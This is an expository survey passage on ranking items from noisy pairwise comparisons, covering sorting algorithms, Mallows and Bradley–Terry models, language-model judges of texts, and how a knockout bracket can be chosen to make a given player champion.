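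Approximate solutions are available for all tournaments. Coppersmith, Fleischer and Rudra proved that sorting by wins produces at most five times the smallest possible number of upsets, and that the ratio comes arbitrarily close to five for some tournaments. Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy gave a method that comes within any chosen percentage of the minimum. Its running time is polynomial in the number of items but doubly exponential in the precision, so very close approximations are impractical.

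A ranking with few upsets can still have large dislocations. With 1,000 items and 25 percent errors, even the true order has about 125,000 upsets. A ranking with 1 percent more has about 1,250 extra upsets. Reversing a pair adds half an upset on average, so such a ranking could have about 2,500 reversed pairs. For a fixed percentage of extra upsets, this number grows with *n*², whereas the most likely order reverses only order *n* pairs. Ranking by win counts also looks good when judged by total upsets, because it adds only order *n*^(3/2) upsets to a total of order *n*².

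The exact problem is easier when errors are random than when the comparison results are arbitrary, because random errors leave the best order close to the true one. The results that make the problem hard are constructed deliberately, and independent errors almost never produce them.

### Faster methods

Later researchers looked for any order with equally small dislocations, up to constant factors, instead of the most likely order. Klein and colleagues published BucketSort, which takes time of order *n*². *Sorting with Recurrent Comparison Errors* (Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues, 2017) introduced WindowSort, which also bounds the total dislocation, and gave the first proofs that no algorithm can improve on a maximum dislocation of order log *n* or a total dislocation of order *n*.

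WindowSort counts wins repeatedly, each time among fewer items. In each round it compares every item only with those up to 2*w* places to its left and right, estimates a new position from the wins, re-sorts the list, and halves *w*. When every item is already within *w* places of its true position, comparisons with more distant items add no information, so leaving them out removes only noise and makes the next estimate more precise. The list keeps improving until *w* is of order log *n*, when too few comparisons remain to average out the errors for every item.

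The proof requires that at most *w*/4 of up to 8*w* comparisons are wrong, so it needs an error rate below 1/32. Shrinking the window more slowly raises this limit to 1/16. In the researchers' experiments, WindowSort's total dislocation appeared to grow in proportion to *n* even for error rates up to 1/5.

Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues (2018) reached a running time of order *n* log *n* in *Optimal Sorting with Persistent Comparison Errors*. The 2025 version of the method, called RiffleSort, works at higher error rates. It first sorts a random sample of about √*n* items. In each later round, it roughly doubles the list by finding an approximate place for every new item and inserting them all at once, then repairs the order with BasketSort, a refinement of WindowSort. Each repair takes time proportional to the number of items times the current maximum dislocation, so repairs are fast while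 the list stays nearly sorted.

Inserting many items at once could go wrong if a large number of them belonged in the same gap, since their order is unknown. Random selection reduces this risk. About half the items in each enlarged list are old ones, spread at random through the true order, so long stretches of almost entirely new items are very unlikely.

| Method | Running time | Error rate | Maximum dislocation | Total dislocation |
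|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braverman and Mossel, 2008 | *n*^(3 + *f*(*p*)) | below 1/2 | log *n* | *n* |
| BucketSort, Klein and colleagues | *n*² | up to 1/20 | log *n* | *n* log *n* |
| WindowSort, 2017 | *n*² | below 1/16 | log *n* | *n* on average |
| Later method by the WindowSort team | about *n*^1.5 | below 1/16 | log *n* | *n* on average |
| Geissmann and colleagues, 2018 | *n* log *n* | below 1/16 | log *n* | *n* |
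| RiffleSort, 2025 | *n* log *n* | below 1/4 | log *n* | *n* |
| Lower limit for any method | *n* log *n* | any fixed rate | log *n* | *n* on average |

All entries except the error rates leave out constant factors. The lower limit on running time follows from ordinary sorting. If a method could nearly sort a list in less than order *n* log *n* time, a few error-free comparisons between nearby items could finish sorting it, and the total time would be less than sorting requires even without errors.

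RiffleSort's limit of 1/4 applies when every pair has the same error rate. If the rates differ and only a ceiling on them is known, the ceiling must be below 1/11. Geissmann and colleagues leave open whether order *n* log *n* time is enough for every error rate below one half. The constants in the proof are also very large. The bound on the average dislocation is more than 300,000 places at any error rate, so it guarantees nothing for a list of 1,000 items, or even 100,000.

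### When most pairs have no answer

Few real collections include every pair. Mao, Weed and Rigollet (2017), in *Minimax Rates and Efficient Algorithms for Noisy Sorting*, studied what happens when the available comparisons are a random selection. With *N* comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, they proved that the smallest Kemeny distance any method can guarantee on average is of order

*n*³ / (*N*(½ − *p*)²),

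or order *n*² if that is smaller. When *N* is about *n*²/2, as in a full round of comparisons, this becomes order *n* for a fixed error rate, in agreement with Braverman and Mossel. Having a tenth of the comparisons makes the error about ten times as large. If *N* is only of order *n*, the error is of order *n*², and the ranking may be little better than a shuffle.

Choosing pairs at random is much less efficient than using earlier results to choose each pair. Braverman and Mossel's algorithm achieves a Kemeny distance of order *n* with order *n* log *n* well-chosen comparisons. The same number of random comparisons leaves a distance of order *n*²/log *n*, because most of them compare items so far apart that their order was in little doubt.

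The method that achieves the best possible error is too slow to use in practice, so Mao and colleagues also designed a fast one. It first scores each item by its number of wins. Where one item is clearly ahead of another, the next stage removes the noise from that pair by replacing the actual result with the expected one. It then recalculates the scores, settles more pairs, and repeats. The number of stages grows as log log *n*, and the total time is of order *n*² log log *n*. The guaranteed error is larger than the best possible by a factor of about log *n* × log log *n*. In simulations with an error rate of 25 percent and a tenth of all pairs compared, the Kemeny distance grew almost in proportion to *n* for lists of 1,000 to 10,000 items.

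Their proof of the best possible error also holds when some answers are more reliable than the assumed rate, even if someone who knows the true order corrects some of the wrong results. In some other statistical problems, such selective corrections weaken the guarantees, even though each one makes the data more accurate.

### Whole rankings

Judges sometimes rank all the items instead of comparing separate pairs. In the Mallows model, the probability of a ranking is proportional to φ^*d*, where *d* is its Kemeny distance from the true order and φ = *p*/(1 − *p*). At *p* = 0.25, φ is one third, so each additional reversed pair makes a ranking one third as probable.

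Generating a Mallows ranking from pairwise comparisons means drawing a full set of them and starting over whenever the set contains a cycle. For 1,000 items at an error rate of 25 percent, the chance that a set contains no cycle is about 1 in 10^62,000. Sets without a cycle have far fewer errors than usual, so a single Mallows ranking is already close to the true order.

One can build the ranking by inserting the items one at a time, from best to worst. Each item that goes in *i* places too high reverses *i* pairs, which multiplies the ranking's probability by φ^*i*. Braverman and Mossel use this to show that an item ends up *i* or more places from its true position with probability below 2φ^*i*/(1 − φ). With φ at one third, the chance of being at least five places off is at most about 1.2 percent. Unlike in the comparison model, the probability that the best item comes first does not approach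 zero as the list grows.

Averaging positions works for whole rankings because each judge usually places an item near its true position, and large deviations are exponentially rare. With *r* independent rankings and a fixed φ, the average position of every item is within order log *n*/*r* of its true position with high probability. Sorting by average position therefore gives a good starting order, which the dynamic programming described above can turn into the most likely one. As *r* increases, items need to move shorter distances from the starting order, and the running time approaches order *n*.

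The Kemeny rule chooses the order with the smallest total Kemeny distance to all the rankings, which is the most likely order in this model. Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2015), in *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?*, proved that no other rule needs fewer rankings to recover the true order exactly with a given probability. The Kemeny rule needs on the order of log *n* rankings.

Exact recovery is possible here because each new ranking contains an independent answer about every pair of neighbours. At *p* = 0.25, a ranking puts any given pair in the right order at least 75 percent of the time, so a majority of enough rankings will order every pair correctly. With 109 rankings, the previous section's bound for a majority of *m* votes, ½ × (4*p*(1 − *p*))^(*m*/2), puts the chance of a wrong majority on any one pair below 1 in 12 million. Over the 499,500 pairs among 1,000 items, these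 chances add up to less than 5 percent, so 109 rankings are enough for a 95 percent chance of recovering the whole order. Caragiannis and colleagues' lower bound implies that any rule needs at least 9 rankings. With a single answer per pair, an average of 125 of the 500 neighbouring pairs stay wrong however the answers are analysed.

The number of rankings needed depends heavily on how they are combined. Sorting the items by how often they come first, as in a plurality vote, ignores nearly all the information, because items near the bottom almost never come first. Caragiannis and colleagues show that the number of rankings needed then grows exponentially with the number of items. For 20 items with φ at one third, their bound is more than 48 million rankings for a 75 percent chance of success. They prove that the Borda count, which is equivalent to averaging positions, needs only polynomially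 many rankings in the number of items.

The Kemeny rule is hard to compute when the rankings are arbitrary. Madarasi (2026), in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings*, proved that it is NP-hard even for three rankings that split two to one on every pair. Dominik Peters independently proved the same result with a reduction produced by an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. The problem is easy with one or two rankings. It is also easy with any number of rankings if more than two thirds of them agree on every pair, because the majorities then contain no cycle and give the best order directly. Enough independent Mallows rankings also prevent cycles, by making every majority correct.

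*Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) applies the Mallows model to AI agents, treating each task as a voter that ranks the agents by performance. In its simulations with φ = 0.3 (an error rate of 23 percent), the Kemeny rule recovered the true order every time. Adding a task has the same effect as adding a judge, provided the task's deviations from the true order are independent of those of the other tasks.

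## Error rates that depend on how close the items are

A constant error rate is unrealistic because errors tend to be more common when the items are similar. Shah and Wainwright (2018), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, asked 64 online workers which image in each pair contained fewer biological cells. The workers were wrong 9.8 percent of the time, and more often when the two counts were close.

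The Thurstone and Bradley–Terry models allow for this by giving each item a score. The true order is the order of the scores. The error rate for a pair is near one half when the two scores are almost equal and near zero when they are far apart.

### From score gaps to win probabilities

In the Thurstone model, an item's apparent quality varies around its score from one look to the next, following a bell curve, and the judge picks whichever item looks better at that moment. The difference between two independent quantities of this kind also follows a bell curve. In suitable units, item *i* therefore beats item *j* with probability

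Φ(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ),

where *s*ᵢ and *s*ⱼ are the scores and Φ(*x*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. The Bradley–Terry model replaces Φ with the logistic function, which gives

1 / (1 + *e*^−(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ)).

The two curves are almost the same shape. If we multiply Thurstone's gaps by 1.7 before putting them into the Bradley–Terry formula, the two probabilities never differ by much more than one percentage point, so people usually choose whichever model is more convenient. *Fullrank* (Niederman, 2025) describes a tool that asks a user to compare items and then estimates how probable each ranking is. Niederman used Thurstone's model because he found the Bradley–Terry model awkward for that calculation.

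In the Bradley–Terry model, if we call π = *e*^*s* an item's strength, then *i* beats *j* with probability πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ), or at odds of πᵢ to πⱼ. Odds therefore multiply along a chain. If A beats B at odds of 3 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, then under the model A must beat C at 6 to 1, or 86 percent of the time. This is a strong assumption, and it may be false for real items.

| Score gap | Chance that the better item wins | Comparisons for a majority that is right 95% of the time |
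|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | about 1,080 |
| 0.2 | 55.0% | about 270 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 11 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 3 |

For a small gap *d*, the better item wins with probability about ½ + *d*/4, so the previous section's exponential bound on a wrong majority becomes about exp(−*Qd*²/8) for *Q* comparisons. Keeping this bound fixed requires *Q* to grow as 1/*d*², so doubling the gap from 0.1 to 0.2 divides the number of comparisons needed by four. Heckel, Shah and colleagues (2016), in *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help*, proved a lower bound that rules out any method with slower growth. Recovering the complete order will therefore use most of the comparisons on the closest pairs, whose order matters least.

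### Fitting the scores

Let *w*ᵢⱼ be the number of times *i* has beaten *j*. If the comparisons are independent, the probability of all the results, given the strengths, is the product of

(πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ))^*w*ᵢⱼ

over every ordered pair of items. This is the likelihood, and maximum likelihood means choosing the strengths that make it as large as possible. (Developers use the same formula to train reward models, with a neural network supplying the scores.) At the maximum, each item's expected number of wins equals its actual number. Zermelo's method finds those strengths by repeated correction.

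1. Give every item a strength of 1.
2. Take one item. For each of its comparisons, calculate 1/(its own strength + the opponent's strength), and add these up.
3. Divide the item's number of wins by that sum. The result is its new strength.
4. Do the same for the other items, and keep going round until the strengths settle.

Suppose there are only two items, A and B, and A has won three of their four comparisons, so the ratio of A's strength to B's should be 3. The first round gives strengths of 1.5 for A and 0.625 for B, a ratio of 2.4. The second round gives a ratio of 2.87, and the ratio gets closer to 3 in later rounds.

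Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, rearranged the same equation to get a faster rule:

new πᵢ = Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼπⱼ/(πᵢ + πⱼ) ÷ Σⱼ *w*ⱼᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ).

In the example, this sets A's strength to 3 and leaves B's at 1, so one round is enough. On some larger collections, Newman's rule was more than a hundred times faster than Zermelo's. However, *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (Han, Lu and Xu, 2026) showed that Newman's rule may never settle if all the strengths are updated at the same time. In the example, simultaneous updates take A and B from 1 and 1 to 3 and ⅓, then back to 1 and 1, and so on forever. With one update at a time, the method always converges when a solution exists.

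The comparisons determine the scores only up to an added constant, because adding 5 to every score doesn't change the gaps between them, and so doesn't change the probabilities. Newman sets the average score to zero. An item's strength is then its odds of beating an average opponent, but a score still has no meaning outside the list.

A finite solution exists only if the graph of wins is strongly connected, meaning that we can get from any item to any other by following arrows from winner to loser. Han and colleagues state the same condition as a requirement that, however we divide the items into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other.

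The five-item example from the first section fails this test. A, B and C beat each other in a cycle, all three beat D and E, and E beats D. Since neither D nor E ever beats one of the top three, moving the top three further ahead always makes the results more probable, so the best gap is infinite. The gap between E and D is infinite for the same reason. Within the cycle, each item has one win and one loss, so the Bradley–Terry fit gives A, B and C equal scores, whereas three different orders tie for the fewest contradictions.

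Newman's remedy is to assume in advance that an item's chance of beating an average opponent is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. This is equivalent to adding one imaginary win and one imaginary loss against an average opponent to every item's record. An item that has won all three of its matches against average opponents then counts as having won four out of five, so its estimated chance of winning the next one is 80 percent instead of 100 percent.

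When every pair has met equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks the items by number of wins. All the items have faced the same opposition, so a higher score means more expected wins, and the fit makes each item's expected wins equal its actual wins. The fit can improve on a ranking by wins only when some items have had harder opponents or more matches than others.

### Rank Centrality

Negahban, Oh and Shah (2012), in *Rank Centrality*, estimate the strengths in a different way, by following a random walk from item to item.

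1. Start at any item.
2. Pick one of the items that it has met, at random.
3. Move to that item with a probability equal to its share of the wins between the two. Otherwise stay.
4. Continue for a long time. The fraction of time spent at each item is its estimated strength.

The walk also gets some extra chances to stay at items with few opponents, so that every particular opponent comes up equally often. A standard matrix calculation gives the long-run fractions directly, so nobody has to simulate the walk.

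With two items and three wins out of four for A, the walk leaves A with probability ¼ and leaves B with probability ¾. It spends three quarters of its time at A, because moves from A to B (¾ × ¼) are then exactly as frequent as moves from B to A (¼ × ¾). The same balance holds for every pair in a longer list if the shares of wins match the Bradley–Terry probabilities, since

πᵢ × πⱼ/(πᵢ + πⱼ) = πⱼ × πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ).

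Observed shares of wins are noisy, so the walk gives only approximate strengths. Negahban and colleagues proved that slightly more than order *n* log *n* comparisons of random pairs are enough to make the error small. With substantially fewer, some items would probably have no comparisons. More comparisons are needed if they form clusters with few links between them, such as two leagues whose teams seldom meet, because the walk then takes a long time to cross from one cluster to the other.

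In simulations with 400 items, Rank Centrality was about as accurate as maximum likelihood. Ranking items by their percentage of wins was less accurate, and some of its error remained however many times the researchers repeated the chosen comparisons. Each item was compared with only a sample of the others, and repeating those comparisons cannot correct for an unusually strong or weak sample.

Chen, Gao and Zhang (2020), in *Partial Recovery for Top-k Ranking*, later found a difference between the two better methods. Maximum likelihood and the random-walk approach need the same order of comparisons to identify the best *k* items exactly, but only maximum likelihood achieves the best possible constant factor in general.

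### Assumptions that need no formula

The logistic curve is a guess about how judges behave. We can instead assume only that the probabilities are consistent with an order. Suppose A beats B 60 percent of the time and B beats C 90 percent.

*Weak stochastic transitivity* requires only that A beats C more than half the time. *Strong stochastic transitivity* requires A's win rate against C to be at least the larger of the other two win rates, which is 90 percent here. The Bradley–Terry model gives a specific rate of about 93 percent, because it multiplies the odds to get 1.5 × 9 = 13.5 to 1.

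If A beats C 70 percent of the time, the weak condition holds and the strong one fails. This could happen if A's style of play troubles B in particular. Mao notes that the Thurstone, Bradley–Terry and constant-error models all satisfy the strong condition. Mao and colleagues' result on the smallest achievable Kemeny distance requires only that the better item of every pair wins with at least some fixed probability above one half. If even weak transitivity fails, the probabilities themselves contain a cycle, and more data will not remove it.

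### When counting wins is as good as anything

Shah and Wainwright dropped all of these conditions. They defined an item's win rate as its chance of beating an opponent drawn at random from the list, and sought to recover the order of the win rates. They ranked the items by counting wins in comparisons between random pairs.

Let Δ be the difference in win rate between the *k*th and the (*k* + 1)th items, and *m* the average number of comparisons per item. They proved that counting finds the top *k* items almost certainly if

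Δ ≥ 8√(log *n*/*m*).

If Δ is less than about a fiftieth of that, every method fails at least one time in seven for some sets of probabilities. This holds even when the method may assume that the data follow a Bradley–Terry model. Counting is therefore optimal up to a constant factor, but the constant is large. The proof does not rule out a method that succeeds with about 1/3,000 as many comparisons.

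Their simulations suggest that counting works better in practice. They compared it with Spectral MLE, a method designed for the Bradley–Terry model, at finding the best 125 of 500 items. Both methods succeeded when the data followed the model. When the researchers added a single item that always beat the top quarter of the list and always lost to everything else, Spectral MLE failed. Counting still succeeded, and took less than a hundred-thousandth of the computing time. It also made fewer mistakes on the cell images.

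This result holds only if the pairs are random, or at least balanced. Counting became unreliable in another simulation, where the best item met mostly strong opponents and the second best met mostly weak ones. The result also depends on what "best" means. In a list of 100 items, A might beat B 60 percent of the time and the other 98 items 70 percent of the time, while B beats those 98 items 90 percent of the time. Counting will put B first, which is correct if "best" means having the highest win rate, but A is the Condorcet winner. Strong stochastic transitivity rules out such conflicts.

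Heckel and colleagues asked whether a formula helps more when the method can choose its comparisons as it goes. In each round, their method compares every undecided item with a random opponent. It updates each item's estimated win rate and margin of error, and stops comparing an item once its place is clear. If the win rates of neighbouring items differ by about 1/*n*, then, ignoring logarithmic factors, the method finds the top *k* items with order *n*² comparisons, while comparing random pairs throughout takes order *n*³.

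They proved that knowing the exact formula behind the probabilities, whether Bradley–Terry, Thurstone or another of the same kind, can reduce the number of comparisons by at most a logarithmic factor, unless some results are almost certain. If the better item nearly always wins, the problem is close to ordinary sorting, and a method that exploits this finds the best item with order *n* log *n* comparisons, while theirs takes order *n*² log *n*.

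Relying on a formula can also be risky. Heckel and colleagues generated data for ten items from a Bradley–Terry model, then replaced some of the probabilities with random numbers. After only a few replacements, two methods built for more regular data began to need far more comparisons and to pick the wrong winner, while the guarantee for their own method held throughout.

### Two verdicts on counting wins

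These results and those in the previous section are both correct, though they seem to conflict, because they concern different probabilities and measures of success. In the previous section, counting wins left errors that grow with √*n*, while the most likely order did far better.

With a constant error rate, only direct comparisons between two neighbours give evidence about which is better. Their win rates differ by only (1 − 2*p*)/*n*, so by Shah and Wainwright's formula, counting needs order *n*³ log *n* comparisons to recover the exact order. Taking a majority vote on each pair separately needs only order *n*² log *n*.

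In the Bradley–Terry model, a slightly better item is slightly more likely to beat each opponent. When neighbours are close, the odds in their direct comparison are close to 50–50, and most of the evidence about their order is spread thinly over their comparisons with all the other items. Adding up wins is then the right way to combine that evidence. Shah and Wainwright claim that counting wins is optimal for the hardest set of probabilities with a given difference in win rates, and the hard cases in their proof also spread the evidence over many opponents. Their theorem does not rule out a better method for constant errors, which are an easier case with the same difference.

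They also require exact recovery of either the top *k* items or the whole order, whereas Braverman and Mossel studied how far items are from their true places. Under exact recovery, a ranking that is wrong by two places and one that is wrong by twenty-seven both count as failures.

The choice of method therefore depends on which pairs produce errors. If errors are concentrated in close pairs, as with the cell images, it is hard to improve on counting each item's wins in a balanced set of comparisons, and a Bradley–Terry fit is useful mainly for correcting an unbalanced schedule. If errors are as common between distant items as between neighbours, counting wins wastes information, and so does a Bradley–Terry fit, because the two methods produce the same order on balanced data.

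### Which mistakes matter to a ranking

A judge that errs mostly on close pairs can be wrong often and still produce a good ranking. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, September 2026) applied this argument to AI models that compare texts. Researchers usually test these models by how often they agree with people on individual pairs, or by whether they give the same answer when the order of the two texts is swapped, and both tests count every pair equally.

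In the Bradley–Terry model, the higher-scored item in a pair with score gap *d* is *e*^*d* times as likely to win as to lose. For a gap of 0.1 the factor is 1.1, so choosing the lower-scored item is hardly evidence against the judge. For a gap of 2 the factor is 7.4, so the same choice is stronger evidence. Mistakes on distant pairs also distort the ranking more, because they move good items down and bad ones up.

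Brocai and Becker first simulated judges that all agreed with human comparisons exactly 60 percent of the time and differed only in which pairs they disagreed on. The correlation between a judge's ranking and the true one fell sharply as its disagreements moved from close pairs to distant ones, a difference that could not be detected from raw agreement.

They then tested six small language models on 200 school reading passages that teachers had compared for ease of understanding and 200 student essays that people had marked from 1 to 6. Each model judged every pair twice, with the order of the texts reversed the second time. GPT-5.4 mini gave the same verdict both times for 66 percent of the closest quarter of passage pairs and 96 percent of the most distant quarter.

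Overall consistency was a poor guide to the quality of the rankings. On the reading passages, Gemma 3 4B was consistent only 22 percent of the time, because it usually chose whichever text came first. Its ranking still had a correlation of 0.68 with the teachers', almost the same as the 0.69 for GPT-5.4 nano, which was consistent 78 percent of the time. Showing each pair in both orders turned Gemma's inconsistent verdicts into ties, and the remaining verdicts, mostly on distant pairs, were enough to rank the passages. Across the twelve combinations of model and collection, ranking quality correlated at 0.90 with consistency on distant pairs, 0.56 with overall consistency and 0.25 with consistency on close pairs.

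Only the first of those three correlations was statistically significant. However, the twelve data points come from the same six models used twice, and they are too few to show that overall consistency is uninformative. The experiments with real models also measured consistency, so the claim that raw agreement with people is misleading rests on the simulation and the theory. In the simulation, the differences between judges shrank as their agreement with people rose. Both collections come from education. The essay marks are so coarse that 28 percent of the pairs were tied, but leaving those pairs out did not change the pattern.

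How much a mistake matters also depends on the measure. Kemeny distance counts every reversed pair equally, while Negahban and colleagues prefer a measure that weights each reversed pair by the squared difference in strength. Mistakes on close pairs count for little in their measure and in the correlations that Brocai and Becker report. These mistakes matter a lot when the ranking is meant to separate near-equals, and Brocai and Becker accept that close pairs will matter more for leaderboards of the strongest AI models.

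## How the format of a tournament can decide its winner

A full ranking can draw on every comparison, but a knockout among *n* players uses only *n* − 1 of them, and the bracket determines which. An organiser who already knows how every possible match would end can therefore choose which results count. The tournament fixing problem is to decide whether some bracket makes a given player the champion.

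Suppose eight players are ranked 1 to 8 and the stronger player always wins, except that 8 beats 1, 2 and 7. An organiser who wants 8 to win can use this bracket:

| | First round | Semi-final | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 8 beats 7, 2 beats 3 | 8 beats 2 | 8 beats 1 |
| Second half | 1 beats 4, 5 beats 6 | 1 beats 5 | |

Player 8 would lose to 3, 4, 5 or 6 but never meets them, because other players knock them out first.

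Player 8 ranks very differently when all 28 results are counted. The order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 7 contradicts only two results, 8's wins over 1 and 2, and every other order contradicts more. The most likely order therefore puts 8 seventh, one place from its true position.

Player 8 would seldom win if the bracket were drawn at random. Swapping the two sides of any of the seven matches changes nothing, so there are 8!/2⁷ = 315 different brackets. Player 8 needs three wins and can beat only 1, 2 and 7, so it must meet all three. It must meet 7 in the first round, because 7 loses to everyone, and then either 2 in the semi-final and 1 in the final, or 1 in the semi-final and 2 in the final. In the first case, 2 can have any of four first-round opponents (3, 4, 5 or 6), and the four players in the other half can be paired in three ways, all of which 1 wins. That makes 12 brackets. The second case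 gives another 12, so 8's chance is 24/315 = 8/105, or 7.6 percent.

| Player | Brackets won, out of 315 | Chance in a random bracket |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 228 | 72.4% |
| 2 | 30 | 9.5% |
| 3 | 27 | 8.6% |
| 4 | 6 | 1.9% |
| 5, 6 and 7 | 0 | 0% |
| 8 | 24 | 7.6% |

Five of the eight players can be champion, depending on the bracket.

### Kings and superkings

Trying every bracket soon becomes impossible as the number of players grows. *Fixing Balanced Knockout and Double Elimination Tournaments* (Aziz, Gaspers and colleagues, 2018) puts the number of different draws for the 128 players in the Wimbledon men's singles at about 2.27 × 10¹⁷⁷. Researchers have therefore looked for properties that guarantee a winning bracket exists and allow it to be built quickly. Their results assume that the number of players is a power of two, so that nobody skips the first round.

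The most useful of these properties is being a king. A king is a player who, for every opponent, either beats that opponent or beats someone who does. Player 8 is a king because it beats players 1 and 2, and players 3, 4, 5 and 6 all lose to them.

Being a king is neither sufficient nor necessary for a player to be able to win some bracket. A player whose only win is over someone who beats everybody else is a king, but cannot win more than one match. Player 4 is not a king, because it loses to 3 and beats nobody who beats 3, but it can win six of the brackets above.

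Vassilevska Williams (2010) proved in *Fixing a Tournament* that a king who beats at least *n*/2 of the *n* players can always be made champion. Beating *n*/2 − 1 may not be enough. Suppose only one of the players the king beats, the helper, can beat any of the *n*/2 players who beat the king. Those *n*/2 players can then be eliminated only by each other or by the helper, so the helper would have to win a part of the bracket containing itself and all of them. Because that is more than half the field, it must be the whole bracket, and the helper would be champion instead of the king.

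Player 8 beats three players, one short of half the field. *Manipulating Stochastically Generated Single-Elimination Tournaments for Nearly All Players* (Stanton and Vassilevska Williams, 2011) gives a weaker condition that covers this case. A king can be made champion if it beats more players than there are opponents who both beat it and have more wins in total. Four players beat player 8, but only players 3 and 4 have more wins than it does. Player 8 beats three players, so it meets the condition.

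Their proof builds the bracket one round at a time.

1. Match as many dangerous opponents as possible with players who beat them and whom the favourite beats.
2. Match the remaining players whom the favourite beats with any other opponents of the favourite that they can eliminate.
3. Give the favourite an opponent it beats. If none is left over, take one from a match made in step 2.
4. Pair off everyone else, as far as possible within the same group.
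5. Repeat with the winners. When no dangerous opponents remain, Vassilevska Williams's earlier method can finish the bracket.

For player 8, step 1 can pair 1 with 4 and 2 with 3. Step 2 does nothing, because 7 beats nobody. Step 3 pairs 8 with 7, and step 4 pairs 5 with 6. These pairings are the first round of the organiser's bracket above, and the winners are 1, 2, 5 and 8. Of the other three, only 5 can beat 8, so the second round pairs 1 with 5 and 8 with 2. Players 1 and 8 win, and 8 beats 1 in the final.

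The method works because each set of matches is as large as possible. If an opponent of the favourite advances without facing a player who beats it, nearly all the players who could have beaten it were eliminating others. Those players also advance, so they can eliminate that opponent later.

A superking satisfies a stronger condition, which lets it win a knockout even if it beats only a small part of the field. For every opponent who beats the superking, there are at least log₂ *n* helpers, players who lose to the superking but beat that opponent. With 1,024 players, this means at least ten helpers against each such opponent. The organiser pairs the superking with one player it beats and uses the others it beats to eliminate as many of these opponents as possible. If an opponent survives, at most one of the helpers against it has been eliminated, the one who played the superking. The next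 round has half as many players, and log₂(*n*/2) is one less than log₂ *n*, so the superking is still a superking. When only two players are left, there is no third player to act as a helper, so the superking must beat the other finalist.

*Who Can Win a Single-Elimination Tournament?* (Kim, Suksompong and Vassilevska Williams, 2018) combines these conditions, showing that a king can win if different groups of its opponents satisfy different ones. It also shows that the player with the most wins can always be made champion, and so can any player who comes first in an order with the fewest contradictions. The player a good ranking would put first can therefore always win, but often many others can too.

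### How few upsets it takes

If all results agree with one order, the top player wins under every bracket. A few upsets can change this. In *Rigging Tournament Brackets for Weaker Players* (2011), Stanton and Vassilevska Williams start from a perfect order and reverse *n*/2 results, so that each player in the bottom half beats a different player in the top half. The top *n*/2 − 1 players still beat at least half the field, and each is now a king, meaning that they beat every other player either directly or through someone they beat. With 1,024 players, reversing 512 of the 523,776 results, or about 0.1 percent, is enough for 511 players to each have a bracket they would win.

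Random upsets have a similar effect to those carefully placed ones. In Braverman and Mossel's model with error rate *p*, the weakest player beats about *pn* others, and each of those beats any given opponent with probability at least *p*. So for every opponent, about *p*²*n* or more players lose to the weakest player but beat that opponent. Once *p* is larger than a constant times √(log *n*/*n*), this number comfortably exceeds log₂ *n*, and Vassilevska Williams proved that every player is then very likely to be a superking.

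With 1,024 players and an error rate of 25 percent, the expected number of helpers is at least 63 for every pair of players, and a superking needs only ten. The probability that at least one player fails to be a superking is less than one in ten billion, so an organiser who knows the results can almost certainly make any player champion.

Stanton and Vassilevska Williams proved that far fewer errors are enough. In a large enough field of *n* players, an error rate of *C* ln *n*/*n*, for any constant *C* above 16, lets the organiser choose almost anyone from the top half as the winner. For 8,192 players, they give an error rate of under 2 percent, compared with over 13 percent under the earlier result.

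That comparison considers only error rates. The theorem also excludes a margin of 5*C*√(*n* ln *n*) players just above the halfway point. With 8,192 players and *C* = 17, the margin is about 23,000 players, more than the whole field, so the theorem does not guarantee that any player can win. It begins to cover some players when the field reaches about half a million. The margin is large because the proof uses cautious estimates, so many players in smaller fields may still be able to win.

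Kim and colleagues extended the result to every player, including the weakest, provided that the error rate is at least 64 ln *n*/*n* and the field is large enough. For about a million players, the minimum rate is 0.085 percent, or about one wrong result in 1,200.

1. Start with the stronger half of the players on one side and the weaker half on the other. The weakest player almost certainly beats someone in the top sixth of the field, whom we can call the rival.
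2. The weakest player also beats many other members of the stronger half. Move a small group of these, a constant multiple of log₂ *n*, to the weaker side, and move the same number of weaker players the other way.
3. On the stronger side, the rival is almost certainly a king who beats more than half the players, so some arrangement makes it the winner.
4. On the weaker side, the players moved in step 2 beat nearly everyone and lose to the weakest player. They make it a superking there, so some arrangement makes it the winner of that side.
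5. In the final, the weakest player beats the rival.

No result of this kind can hold at much lower error rates. A champion has to win log₂ *n* matches, but the weakest player would beat only about *pn* of the others on average. If *p* shrinks faster than ln *n*/*n* as the field grows, the weakest player will usually beat too few opponents to win under any bracket. The result of Kim and colleagues is therefore the best possible up to a constant factor.

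The same noisy results can therefore produce a nearly correct ranking and yet let almost any player win a knockout, depending on the bracket. Among 1,024 players with an error rate of 25 percent, even a simple count of wins puts most players fairly close to their true positions, because each wrong result is weighed against many others. The weakest player has about 256 undeserved wins, but ten are enough to win the knockout if the bracket lets each of those ten opponents advance far enough to meet that player.

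### What the organiser has to know

These theorems assume that the organiser knows every result before drawing the bracket. This is reasonable for an election that compares candidates two at a time, if the votes are already in, and for a stored set of comparisons with persistent errors. But in sport, an organiser has only forecasts based on earlier matches and betting odds.

If the organiser doesn't know in advance which matches will be upsets, the choice of bracket may not affect a player's chances. Suppose the organiser of the 1,024-player knockout knows only the true order and the error rate. The weakest player has a 25 percent chance of winning each match, whoever the opponent is, so the chance of winning all ten is 1 in 1,048,576 under every bracket. An organiser who knew the results in advance could raise that chance to near certainty.

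Good forecasts fall between these extremes. In the eight-player example, suppose that each predicted result is right 90 percent of the time, independently of the others. Player 8 then wins the organiser's bracket 55 percent of the time.

Computing the best bracket from such forecasts is also hard. Stanton and Vassilevska Williams cite work by Thuc Vu and colleagues showing that the problem is NP-hard even if every match is either certain or a coin toss. Finding a bracket that comes within any fixed factor of the favourite's best possible chance is NP-hard too.

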